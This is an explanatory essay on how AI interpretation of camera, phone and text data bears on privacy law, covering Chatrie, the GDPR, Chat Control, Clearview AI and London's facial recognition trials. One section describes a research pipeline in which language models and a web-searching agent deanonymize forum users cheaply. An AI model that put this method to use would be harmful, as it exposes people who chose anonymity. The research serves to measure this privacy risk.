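# AI interpretation of surveillance data and the right to privacy

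## The 2015 question and the ideas it needs

AI interpretation of surveillance data means using software to turn recordings of people into statements about who they are, where they went, whom they met, and sometimes what they believe or how ill they are. The recordings come from street cameras, phone networks, email servers and smartphone location logs. Police forces, intelligence agencies, shops, employers and advertisers all want such statements. Until recently, somebody had to watch, listen to or read the recordings, and the cost of that labour left most of them unexamined. Software now does much of the watching, listening and reading, and courts, legislators and computer scientists have had to decide what the right to privacy requires as a result.

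### The privacy item of January 2015

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, included the problem in a research agenda attached to its open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drafted the agenda with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. More than 11,000 people have since signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Hawking and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

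The 23 January version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divides its topics into short-term and long-term priorities. Privacy is among the short-term ones, under "Law and Ethics Research", where the five examples are liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics. The long-term half, which deals with machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, has no privacy heading. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark seem to have regarded privacy as a problem that existing technology already posed.

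Russell and his co-drafters asked how the ability of AI systems to interpret data from "surveillance cameras, phone lines, emails, etc." should interact with the right to privacy. They also asked how privacy risks will interact with cybersecurity and cyberwarfare, and claimed that taking full advantage of AI and big data together "will depend in part on our ability to manage and preserve privacy".

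They cited Peter Singer and Allan Friedman's *Cybersecurity: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2014) for the cybersecurity question. For the claim about big data, they cited a 2011 McKinsey Global Institute report by James Manyika and colleagues on its economic promise, and a 2000 paper by Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant on mining data without exposing individual records. They cited nothing for the question about surveillance, although lawyers and philosophers had by then argued over privacy for more than a century.

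The drafters proposed no answers, but they listed some criteria for judging any policy on AI: whether anyone can verify compliance, whether the policy is enforceable, how far it reduces risk, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change. Verification matters a good deal for surveillance because people on camera can rarely find out what happened to the recording.

The three sentences raise different concerns. The surveillance question is about privacy as a right that may limit what anyone does with AI. The claim about big data is that privacy is necessary for getting value out of data, since people who distrust a system will withhold their records from it. A technique that lets hospitals learn from patient files without revealing any one patient would help with the big-data problem, but it would not protect a pedestrian whom a camera has identified in a crowd. The cybersecurity question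 adds the concern that thieves and hostile states might also interpret the data.

The wording of the privacy question has barely changed. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published the text in the winter issue of *AI Magazine*, "etc." became "and so on" and authors' names replaced the numbered citations. The copy that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) posted online kept "etc." They revised the neighbouring item on autonomous weapons more heavily, adding a question about oppressors and terrorists and asking that responsibility "remain associated with specific human actors".

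### Recording, keeping, interpreting and using

The most important word in the surveillance question is "interpret". Suppose a town council mounts a camera over a shopping street and runs it for a year. The camera collects data by filming the street, and the council stores the data by keeping the files. Interpretation is the step from the files to a statement about a person, such as "this man entered the clinic at 9.14 on 3 March". Somebody may then use the statement by arresting the man, turning down his job application or telling his family.

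A camera that runs all year records 8,760 hours of footage. A full-time employee who watches for about 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to view it, and more than four centuries to view the footage from a hundred such cameras, so nobody watches all of it. If a robbery takes place at ten to five, an officer can look at the hour around it. But hiring enough people to find out where a particular woman went during the whole year would cost too much, even though the council's disks hold many of the facts.

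Now the council buys search software. An officer supplies a photograph, and the software lists the moments at which it finds that face. Or the officer types "man in a red jacket pushing a bicycle" and gets the matching clips. The camera records the same footage as before and the council keeps it for the same length of time, but interpreting it now takes far less work. To answer quickly, such a system will typically have analysed everyone on the street in advance, including the great majority who are of no interest to anyone.

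Before the purchase, people on that street had practical obscurity, meaning they were protected by the human labour it would take to find and combine facts about them. No statute gave them this protection, and the council could end it without deciding to do so. The term comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, about the FBI's compilations of criminal records. Many of the entries were already public in some courthouse, but the justices saw a large difference between facts scattered across the country's files and the same facts in one computerised summary.

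The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows the same loss with real data. Google's Location History service logged the position of a user's phone roughly every two minutes. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union at about the time of the robbery. Google first supplied records for 19 users without their names. Officers narrowed these to nine and then to three, whom Google named, including Okello Chatrie. Police could not have followed these 19 people in advance, because nobody knew the robbery was coming. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

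Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, relied on this change in cost. Following a suspect for a long time was once "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", she wrote, quoting earlier opinions, but police can now reconstruct past movements with "just the click of a button". Obscurity can also return, as it did when Google moved the location records from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. Google told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants.

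The search in *Chatrie* needed no AI, because a phone log already consists of coordinates and times that an ordinary database query can search. Video, speech and free text, which make up most of the 2015 list, were hard to search this way until software could recognise faces and make sense of sentences. AI makes them nearly as searchable as a table of coordinates.

AI interpretation can also yield facts that nobody recorded. Jurewicz, Käfer and Kran (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, argue that AI systems infer sensitive traits from data that people would think harmless to share. One of their examples is a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, in which liking curly fries and thunderstorms on Facebook helped predict a user's intelligence. A rule about collecting intelligence scores would not cover that inference, because nobody collected a score.

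Inferences can be wrong, too. Jurewicz and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model used facial muscle activity to judge whether people were lying, and was right 73 percent of the time. A later team reported 90 percent accuracy, but no other published paper had replicated that result by January 2024. A system may wrongly infer from accurate footage of a nervous man at a counter that he is lying, and he may never learn that a system made that judgment.

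### Three accounts of privacy

Whether the council's software wrongs anybody depends partly on what privacy is. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, gave the classic American account in "The Right to Privacy" (1890), when newspapers had begun to print candid photographs. They defended a right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from the judge Thomas Cooley. On this view, the wrong is intrusion, which means being watched or exposed against one's will. In the street, the natural thing to object to is then the camera itself. The account is less helpful for judging the software, because if no person looks at the footage, it is unclear whether anyone has observed the woman whose face the system indexed. That uncertainty recurs in much of the later legal argument.

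Alan Westin, a scholar of public law, shifted the emphasis from observation to control. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) he described privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. Pedestrians have little control over whether a street camera records them, short of staying at home. But someone who accepts a stranger's passing glance has not agreed to a searchable log of a year's movements, so on Westin's account the software makes matters worse even if the camera was tolerable. The account has difficulty with inference, because people can hardly control the disclosure of a trait when they do not know that their behaviour reveals it.

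Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 article and her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. She holds that a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms govern who the information is about, who shares it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. An engineer who reviews a collision on the shopping street respects the norms under which people walk there, but a council that sends employers a list of staff seen entering the clinic breaks them, even though every visit took place in plain view.

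Nissenbaum's account probably fits the footage best, because it can explain a wrong done with information that was neither secret nor under anyone's control. One difficulty is that norms follow practice, so if face searches become routine, people may come to expect them. Nissenbaum replies that a new practice must also serve the purposes and values of the setting at least as well as the old one did. This is sensible, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what a street is for.

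### The law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe, protects everyone's right to respect for "his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". Correspondence includes phone calls and emails, and camera surveillance may affect private life. The right is qualified, so a public authority may interfere with it if doing so has a basis in law, pursues a listed aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. Judges therefore ask first whether an interference took place and then whether the state can justify it.

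The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 8 to what happens to footage after filming. In *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a council had released footage to the media that showed Geoffrey Peck, in distress, carrying a knife on a high street. Peck did not complain about the filming as such, and he won because the council had disclosed the footage.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government, but does not restrain private companies. Under the test the US Supreme Court restated in *Chatrie*, an official intrusion generally counts as a "search" when a person seeks to keep something private and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. A search for evidence of crime usually requires a warrant from a neutral magistrate, who must find probable cause and specify the scope of the search precisely.

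Six justices agreed that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data, five of them on Kagan's reasoning and Neil Gorsuch on other grounds. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. The holding concerns police obtaining records from a company. It does not settle the case of the shopping street, where police run new software over footage from their own cameras.

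European data protection law covers more of the chain. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It defines "processing" as any operation on such data, and lists collection, storage, retrieval, combination and use as separate examples. It also defines "profiling" as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health, interests, behaviour or movements, which comes close to what interpretation means here. Under these definitions, the council processes personal data when it films recognisable people and again when it searches the film.

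Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some data stronger protection. It prohibits processing data that reveal, for example, ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, as well as data about health or sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. There are ten exceptions, including explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and substantial public interest under a law with suitable safeguards.

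Under the Article 4 definition, biometric data must result from "specific technical processing" of bodily or behavioural characteristics. Ordinary footage of a face therefore does not qualify, and the stricter rule applies only when software analyses the face. A search for a red jacket and a bicycle may well fall outside that rule because clothing is not a bodily characteristic, even though the search can lead an officer to the same man as face analysis would.

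The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

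The GDPR also has a large gap in its coverage of surveillance. Article 2 excludes the work of competent authorities in preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime. The EU adopted a separate directive for that work on the same day. A shop that searches its camera footage by face must comply with the GDPR, while a police force that runs the same search for a suspect must follow the national law that implements the directive.

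## Whether it invades privacy when a machine reads the data

### Posner's argument

In December 2005, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic eavesdropping, had been intercepting Americans' communications without court orders. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, responded in the *Washington Post* that the country had too little domestic intelligence, and he dealt with the privacy objection in a few lines. As Posner (2005), in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, put it, "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

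- People lose privacy when another person learns something about them. (Posner took this for granted.)
- "A computer is not a sentient being", so software that sifts messages does not learn anything in the relevant sense.
- Nobody therefore loses privacy during the sifting. The loss comes, if at all, when an intelligence officer reads what the software picked out.

Posner also claimed that sifting protects privacy. The computers look for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value, and most of the data never reaches an officer.

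Ordinary experience gives the argument some support. Spam filters process nearly every email people receive, and few people feel that a stranger has read their post.

But people may care about more than what another person learns. Someone who knows that software might flag a message will write it differently, or not at all, even if no officer ever opens it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in June 2013. This is suggestive evidence at best about the effect of machine reading, since those readers had reason to fear the agency's analysts as well as its computers. Although a defender of Posner could argue that self-censorship harms only free speech, it seems to harm privacy too, because one reason to protect private correspondence is that people think and speak more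 freely in it.

Few critics dispute that software is not a person, but less follows from this than Posner suggested. Suppose a program marks a traveller as suspicious because of her messages, and a border guard turns her back without knowing why. She misses her flight even though nobody has read the messages. On the morning the article appeared, a contributor to the political blog Daily Kos objected that, because the president had bypassed Congress, the public had no assurance, legal or otherwise, that only a machine would do the flagging. In *Posner forgets himself* (2005), published on Crooked Timber, the sociologist Kieran Healy saw the NSA's move from foreign to domestic spying as typical of officials who watch everyone because they can.

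The claim that sifting protects people assumes that officers would otherwise read everything, but practical obscurity already shielded most messages.

Posner's argument is also weaker now because the technology has changed. The software he described was a filter, which only passed on messages that people had written. A modern language model can infer from ten years of a woman's posts that she is probably a nurse in Leeds with a drinking problem, though she never wrote that. An officer who reads only this inference has learned something about her, so on Posner's own account she has lost privacy, and she may have lost more than if the officer had skimmed the posts himself. The argument now holds only for cases like the spam filter, where the software produces no statement about anyone and nobody acts against the sender.

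### Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Child protection is the hardest case for Posner's critics. Providers can look for known abuse images by computing a short numerical fingerprint of each picture a user sends and comparing it with the fingerprints of images investigators have confirmed as abuse. If nothing matches, no person sees the picture. The victims also have a privacy interest in stopping strangers from sharing recordings of their abuse.

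In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff around a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband, which nobody has a right to hide. Fingerprint matching comes close to meeting that standard. To find new abuse images or adults who are grooming children, however, a classifier has to judge whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse or a conversation is sinister, and it will wrongly flag some family photographs and teenagers' flirtations. If a service carried a billion messages a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one innocent message in 100,000, employees would have 10,000 innocent private messages to look through every day.

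Opponents also object to scanning people who are not under suspicion, however accurate the software is. This objection now divides the European Union's institutions. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics call "Chat Control". It would have extended scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), negotiators have provisionally removed encrypted content from the proposal.

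The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament still disagree about everything else that passes through a provider's servers. In June, Meister (2026) wrote in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the Council wanted to allow but not require services to scan all their users, while the Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. By late November, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the Parliament was still insisting on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, and the Commission sided with the Council. The Council's position fits Posner's view that privacy is barely affected until a person looks at the data. The Parliament wants grounds for suspicion before a scan because it treats the scan itself as the intrusion.

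In July 2026 the EU temporarily reinstated an exemption from its rules on confidential communications, so that platforms can keep checking unencrypted messages while talks on a permanent law continue. The exemption runs until April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. A negotiating session on the permanent law ended without a deal on 29 September, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026), an account by a prominent opponent of the proposal. The next session was due on 8 December. Six days before that date, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that important points remained open. They include whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming, where the comparison with a sniffer dog is weakest.

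### Inference and aggregation

Software produces new statements about people mainly through inference, as with the Facebook likes that helped predict intelligence, and aggregation, which joins facts that reveal little separately. A postcode, a date of birth and a sex are each shared by thousands of people, but Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found that the three together single out 87 percent of the US population. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, and a postal district may have 10,000 residents, so by a rough calculation most residents have a combination that no one else in the district shares.

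Aggregation used to require structured data. In the best-known demonstration, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to named profiles on the film site IMDb by looking for people who had rated the same unusual films. Netflix had published its ratings as a table. Online comments are written in prose, so linking an anonymous commenter to a real person took a skilled investigator hours.

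In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models can identify people from their anonymous posts. A model first summarizes the identifying details in a person's posts, such as a job, a city, a hobby or a turn of phrase. The researchers then convert each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar lists, and search a large pool for the nearest ones. Finally, a stronger model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one or declines to guess. The team also had models score how plausible each match was, so that an attacker could keep only the most plausible ones.

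They measured success by recall, the share of findable people whom the method correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. An attacker who guesses only when confident gains precision but loses recall.

This is hard to test ethically, because checking a guess about a truly anonymous person means exposing them. So Lermen and colleagues built three test sets in which they already knew the answers. For the first, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the names and links from the forum accounts. For the second, they divided Reddit users' comments on films between the main film forum and several smaller ones. For the third, they split Reddit users' histories in time, with a year's gap between the halves, and tried to match the halves again. The older method in the table is adapted from the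 Netflix attack.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, earlier to later | 5,000 | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

Most of the success on the LinkedIn test came from the detailed comparison, since numerical search alone reached only 4.4 percent. In the film forum test, where the figure was low, half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places, and the models saw only their opinions about films. People become easier to identify as they post more. At 90 percent precision, recall rose from 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

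In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. They also ran the agent on interviews with 33 scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They judged that it had identified nine of the scientists, though they could not fully verify this.

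These figures probably overstate how exposed a careful person is. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page were not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. In the main tests, moreover, everyone the attacker looked for was somewhere in the pool. Real searches are less convenient. If a fraction π of the people sought have a match to find, Lermen and colleagues write precision as

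precision = π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F)

where T is the rate of correct matches among people who have one, M the rate of wrong matches among the same people, and F the rate of guesses about people who have no match at all. Take T as 50 percent and both error rates as 1 percent. When everyone has a match, 98 percent of guesses are right. When one person in a hundred does, only a third are right, and a police force acting on the results would mostly be visiting strangers.

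An attacker can compensate by guessing less often. The researchers calculated that if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find, their method would still identify about 9 percent of the people who could be found at 90 percent precision, meaning that 90 percent of its guesses would be correct. They also projected that it would identify about 35 percent at the same precision in a pool of a million candidates, but they tested only up to 10,000 in that experiment and call the projection coarse. I put more weight on the comparison with the older method, which was tested on the same people and failed almost completely.

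### What the state may acquire: *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

American courts have mostly approached these questions by looking at how the government gets the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained at least seven days of a robbery suspect's cell-tower records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because people reasonably expect that nobody is compiling a record of all their movements. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

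The court answered the question by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie*, the case of a credit union robber whom police traced through Google's location records. The warrant covered everyone near the building for one hour, and then two hours of movements for a smaller group, wherever they had gone, including trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

The government argued that two hours of location records reveal too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court rejects this for several reasons. One visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be as private as a month of commuting. Police who can choose any two hours from a complete record will choose the revealing ones, so the short window helps them more than it limits them. An officer also cannot know in advance what the records will show: "Whether something is a search does not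 depend on what it finds." Google's records were also much more detailed than Carpenter's, with about 720 readings a day compared with 101, and they located a phone to within about 20 metres.

The government's other argument was the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court had applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter*, the Court had refused to extend it to phone-mast records, partly because nobody can live normally without a phone. The government replied that Chatrie, unlike Carpenter, had switched the tracking on. Kagan answered that Google prompted users repeatedly, warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and did not tell users how often it would log their position. Almost everything people do on a phone, including sending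 email, requires similar consent, so the government's rule would have left most of modern life unprotected. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's own property.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had knowingly traded his location for a service, and that two hours of location data from around a public building were nothing like the record in *Carpenter*. He also called the decision pointless, since Google had abandoned the system and Chatrie would probably lose anyway because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith. His best point is that bank records can reveal a psychiatrist or a political donation just as location can, yet police still need no warrant for them under the 1976 decision. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements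 he had voluntarily disclosed.

Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains the remaining dispute over the warrant. Chatrie argues that no geofence warrant can be valid, because Google had to search the records of some 500 million users to find the 19 phones near the credit union. This raises a legal version of Posner's question, which is whether software searches every account it scans. If it does, almost everyone searched was someone the police had no good reason to suspect. The warrant looks much narrower if only the 19 results count. The answer will also affect orders that make a search engine name everyone who looked up a particular poison.

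### Data the state buys or already holds

*Chatrie* does not address later analysis of the data or settle whether an agency may buy similar data from a broker, as any company can. Just Security warns that such purchases may escape the Fourth Amendment. Kagan's reasoning arguably suggests that the Amendment should apply, because if users have not truly shared their movements with Google, it is hard to see why they have shared them with whoever buys the data. But her holding concerns police who demand records, and an agency does not need to demand records that a broker is willing to sell.

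Courts have set some limits on how the state may analyse data it lawfully holds. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required a warrant to search the phone of a person under arrest, even though the police already had the phone. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that querying a store of lawfully intercepted messages can be a separate event that must itself be reasonable. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in February 2023. It held that automated analysis of existing police data is a new interference with people's rights because it can produce new knowledge about them. It found the laws of Hesse and Hamburg too permissive. The United States has no comparable general rule.

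A 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon exposed the gap. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

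Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about surveillance only because mass surveillance can be lawful. If the law already forbade everything Anthropic feared, its clause would have placed no new limits on the Pentagon. An agency that buys location files and has a model profile every person in them may well be acting lawfully, and Anthropic's contract would have stopped it where the Constitution might not. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that it could not rely on a model whose maker might restrict it. This argument has force, since elected governments, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters. But it assumes that legislators have already decided what mass analysis should be lawful, and for purchased data they largely have not.

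Two federal courts reached different results in Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon, but neither decided whether the surveillance Anthropic refused to support would violate anyone's privacy. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The San Francisco ruling was based on retaliation and the Washington ruling on a 2018 procurement law.

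### Stolen surveillance data

The 2015 agenda's cybersecurity question arises because any store of surveillance data is a target for people who are not bound by warrants. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied information that the companies had gathered for American police under court orders. Thieves who stole millions of records once had too few people to read them, as did the agencies that collected them. A foreign intelligence service could have software investigate a million people for $1 million to $4 million, based on the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid to identify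 forum users.

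## Identifying people by their faces, and the law on it

People can avoid having a phone log their movements by leaving it at home, but they cannot do the same with their face. This makes face recognition the most direct way to turn camera footage into information about named people.

### How software matches a face

A typical system works in four steps:

1. A detector finds each face in a picture, crops it and straightens it.
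2. A neural network converts the crop into a face template, a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many photographs of the same people, until pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.
3. The software compares the new template with stored templates and scores each pair for similarity. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors x and y: x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way.
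4. If a score passes a chosen threshold, the software reports a possible match.

Whoever runs a face recognition system chooses how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Lowering this threshold helps find more of the people sought but also leads to more strangers being stopped.

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, because the phone only checks a claimed identity. One-to-many identification takes as many comparisons as there are stored templates. If each comparison has a small probability f of a false match, a stranger will match someone in a database of N templates with probability roughly N × f. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, keeping false alerts to one per 10,000 strangers requires an error rate of about one in 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 20 billion photographs would return about 200 false matches. These estimates are rough because errors cluster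 among relatives and lookalikes.

As in the searches for anonymous forum users, most alerts can be false when few of the people scanned are on the list. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90 percent of those 20. It finds 18 and misses two. The number of false alerts depends on the other 99,980 people:

| False matches among people not on the list | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
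|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 470,000 | 18 | about 0.2 | 99% |

About 85 percent of the alerts from the system in the first row are false, even though a vendor could truthfully call it 99.9 percent accurate on strangers. The last row uses the rate that London's police reported from a recent pilot.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells police forces searches of photographs it has copied from the internet. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) sets out how the service works. Automated programs called crawlers visit public web pages, copy pictures of faces, and save each page's address along with any caption or profile name. Clearview computes a template for every face and stores similar templates near one another, which speeds up searching. A police officer uploads a photograph and gets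 back up to 120 similar ones, each with a link to its source. The crawlers do not access password-protected pages. Clearview's own general-purpose crawler also skips pages that website owners have marked as off limits to search engines, but its contractors' crawlers do not.

The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022, and the National Law Review put it at more than 60 billion in 2025. Many of the people in it appeared on web pages that anyone could open, but without the database, a stranger with only a photograph had no practical way to find those pages. A British tribunal examined sample search results, which showed people's partners, jobs and drinking habits, and whether they had ever been arrested.

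Clearview argues that it copies only what people have made public, and that it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. It scored above 99 percent in accuracy tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A US district judge noted that the database has helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 under the GDPR. France added €5.2 million in 2023 when the company did not comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines have been hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint.

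The most detailed legal analysis comes from the British case. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and served it with an enforcement notice. Clearview had no British office, and British customers had only tried the service, running 721 searches by March 2020. The ICO's power to act therefore depended on a clause that extends the GDPR to foreign companies whose data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK.

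A tribunal held in 2023 that Clearview's customers monitor behaviour but Clearview does not, because computing and sorting templates is "an automated, mathematical exercise" that reveals nothing about what anyone has done. It cancelled the fine for a different reason, because the customers were foreign states doing police and security work. The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025, holding that passive, automated collection and sorting for later use can count as monitoring even if no person is watching. For this clause at least, the judges rejected Posner's idea that nothing has happened to anyone until a person looks. They also held that a private company is not exempt from the GDPR just because its customers are police forces.

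The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. According to the campaign group Privacy International, which intervened against the company, Clearview loses outright if it monitors behaviour itself, because it claims no immunity for its own activities. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring anyone and says an order to delete data could end its business. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

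Clearview stores each template with a link to the page where the photograph appeared, and customers pay for the link. Clearview is right that a template alone contains no information about behaviour, but it seems artificial to assess the sorting without the search it is meant to support.

In the United States, Clearview's main difficulty has been an Illinois statute, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. It lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under it. Clearview could not afford anything similar, so lawyers for everyone in its database negotiated a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

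The federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the approval of this settlement on 13 July 2026. Hamilton (2026) explained for the court in *In re Clearview AI* that nobody had represented the people who would get one share. All the named plaintiffs who agreed to the deal lived in the favoured states. The unequal split might well be fair, but the court could not tell.

Clearview lost on procedure, but the substance of the decision was fairly favorable to it. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the objectors, had argued that the settlement made victims endorse the activity they were suing over and did nothing to stop it. Hamilton answered that a settlement could be fair without stopping that activity. The objectors had named no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate, and an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred most sales to private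 parties. The judges left the larger question about Clearview's practices to legislators.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition reverses Clearview's method by comparing many unknown people with a fairly short list. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used it operationally since 2020, mostly from vans. The software immediately deletes the template of anyone it does not match, and officers decide whether to stop the people it does match.

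The Met's best evidence comes from Croydon, in south London, where it mounted cameras on street fixtures in the high street. It ran 24 operations there between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. More than 470,000 people walked past, officers made 173 arrests, and the force counted one false alert. The force also reported an arrest every 35 minutes, so the cameras must have run for about 100 hours. Of the arrests, 37 were for breaching court conditions, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

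These numbers largely refute the objection that most alerts are false. They do not measure how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, because nobody knows who those people were. The evidence that the cameras cut crime is much weaker. *Croydon Town Centre sees positive results from live facial recognition pilot*, from the town centre's business association, Croydon BID, reports that crime fell by 10.5 percent against the same period a year earlier. Without a similar town centre for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the fall, if any, was due to 100 hours of scanning.

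A trial on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces, also with one false match, but led directly to no arrests. An equally accurate system can therefore lead to almost no arrests if few wanted people pass the cameras or the watchlist contains few people whom officers would arrest.

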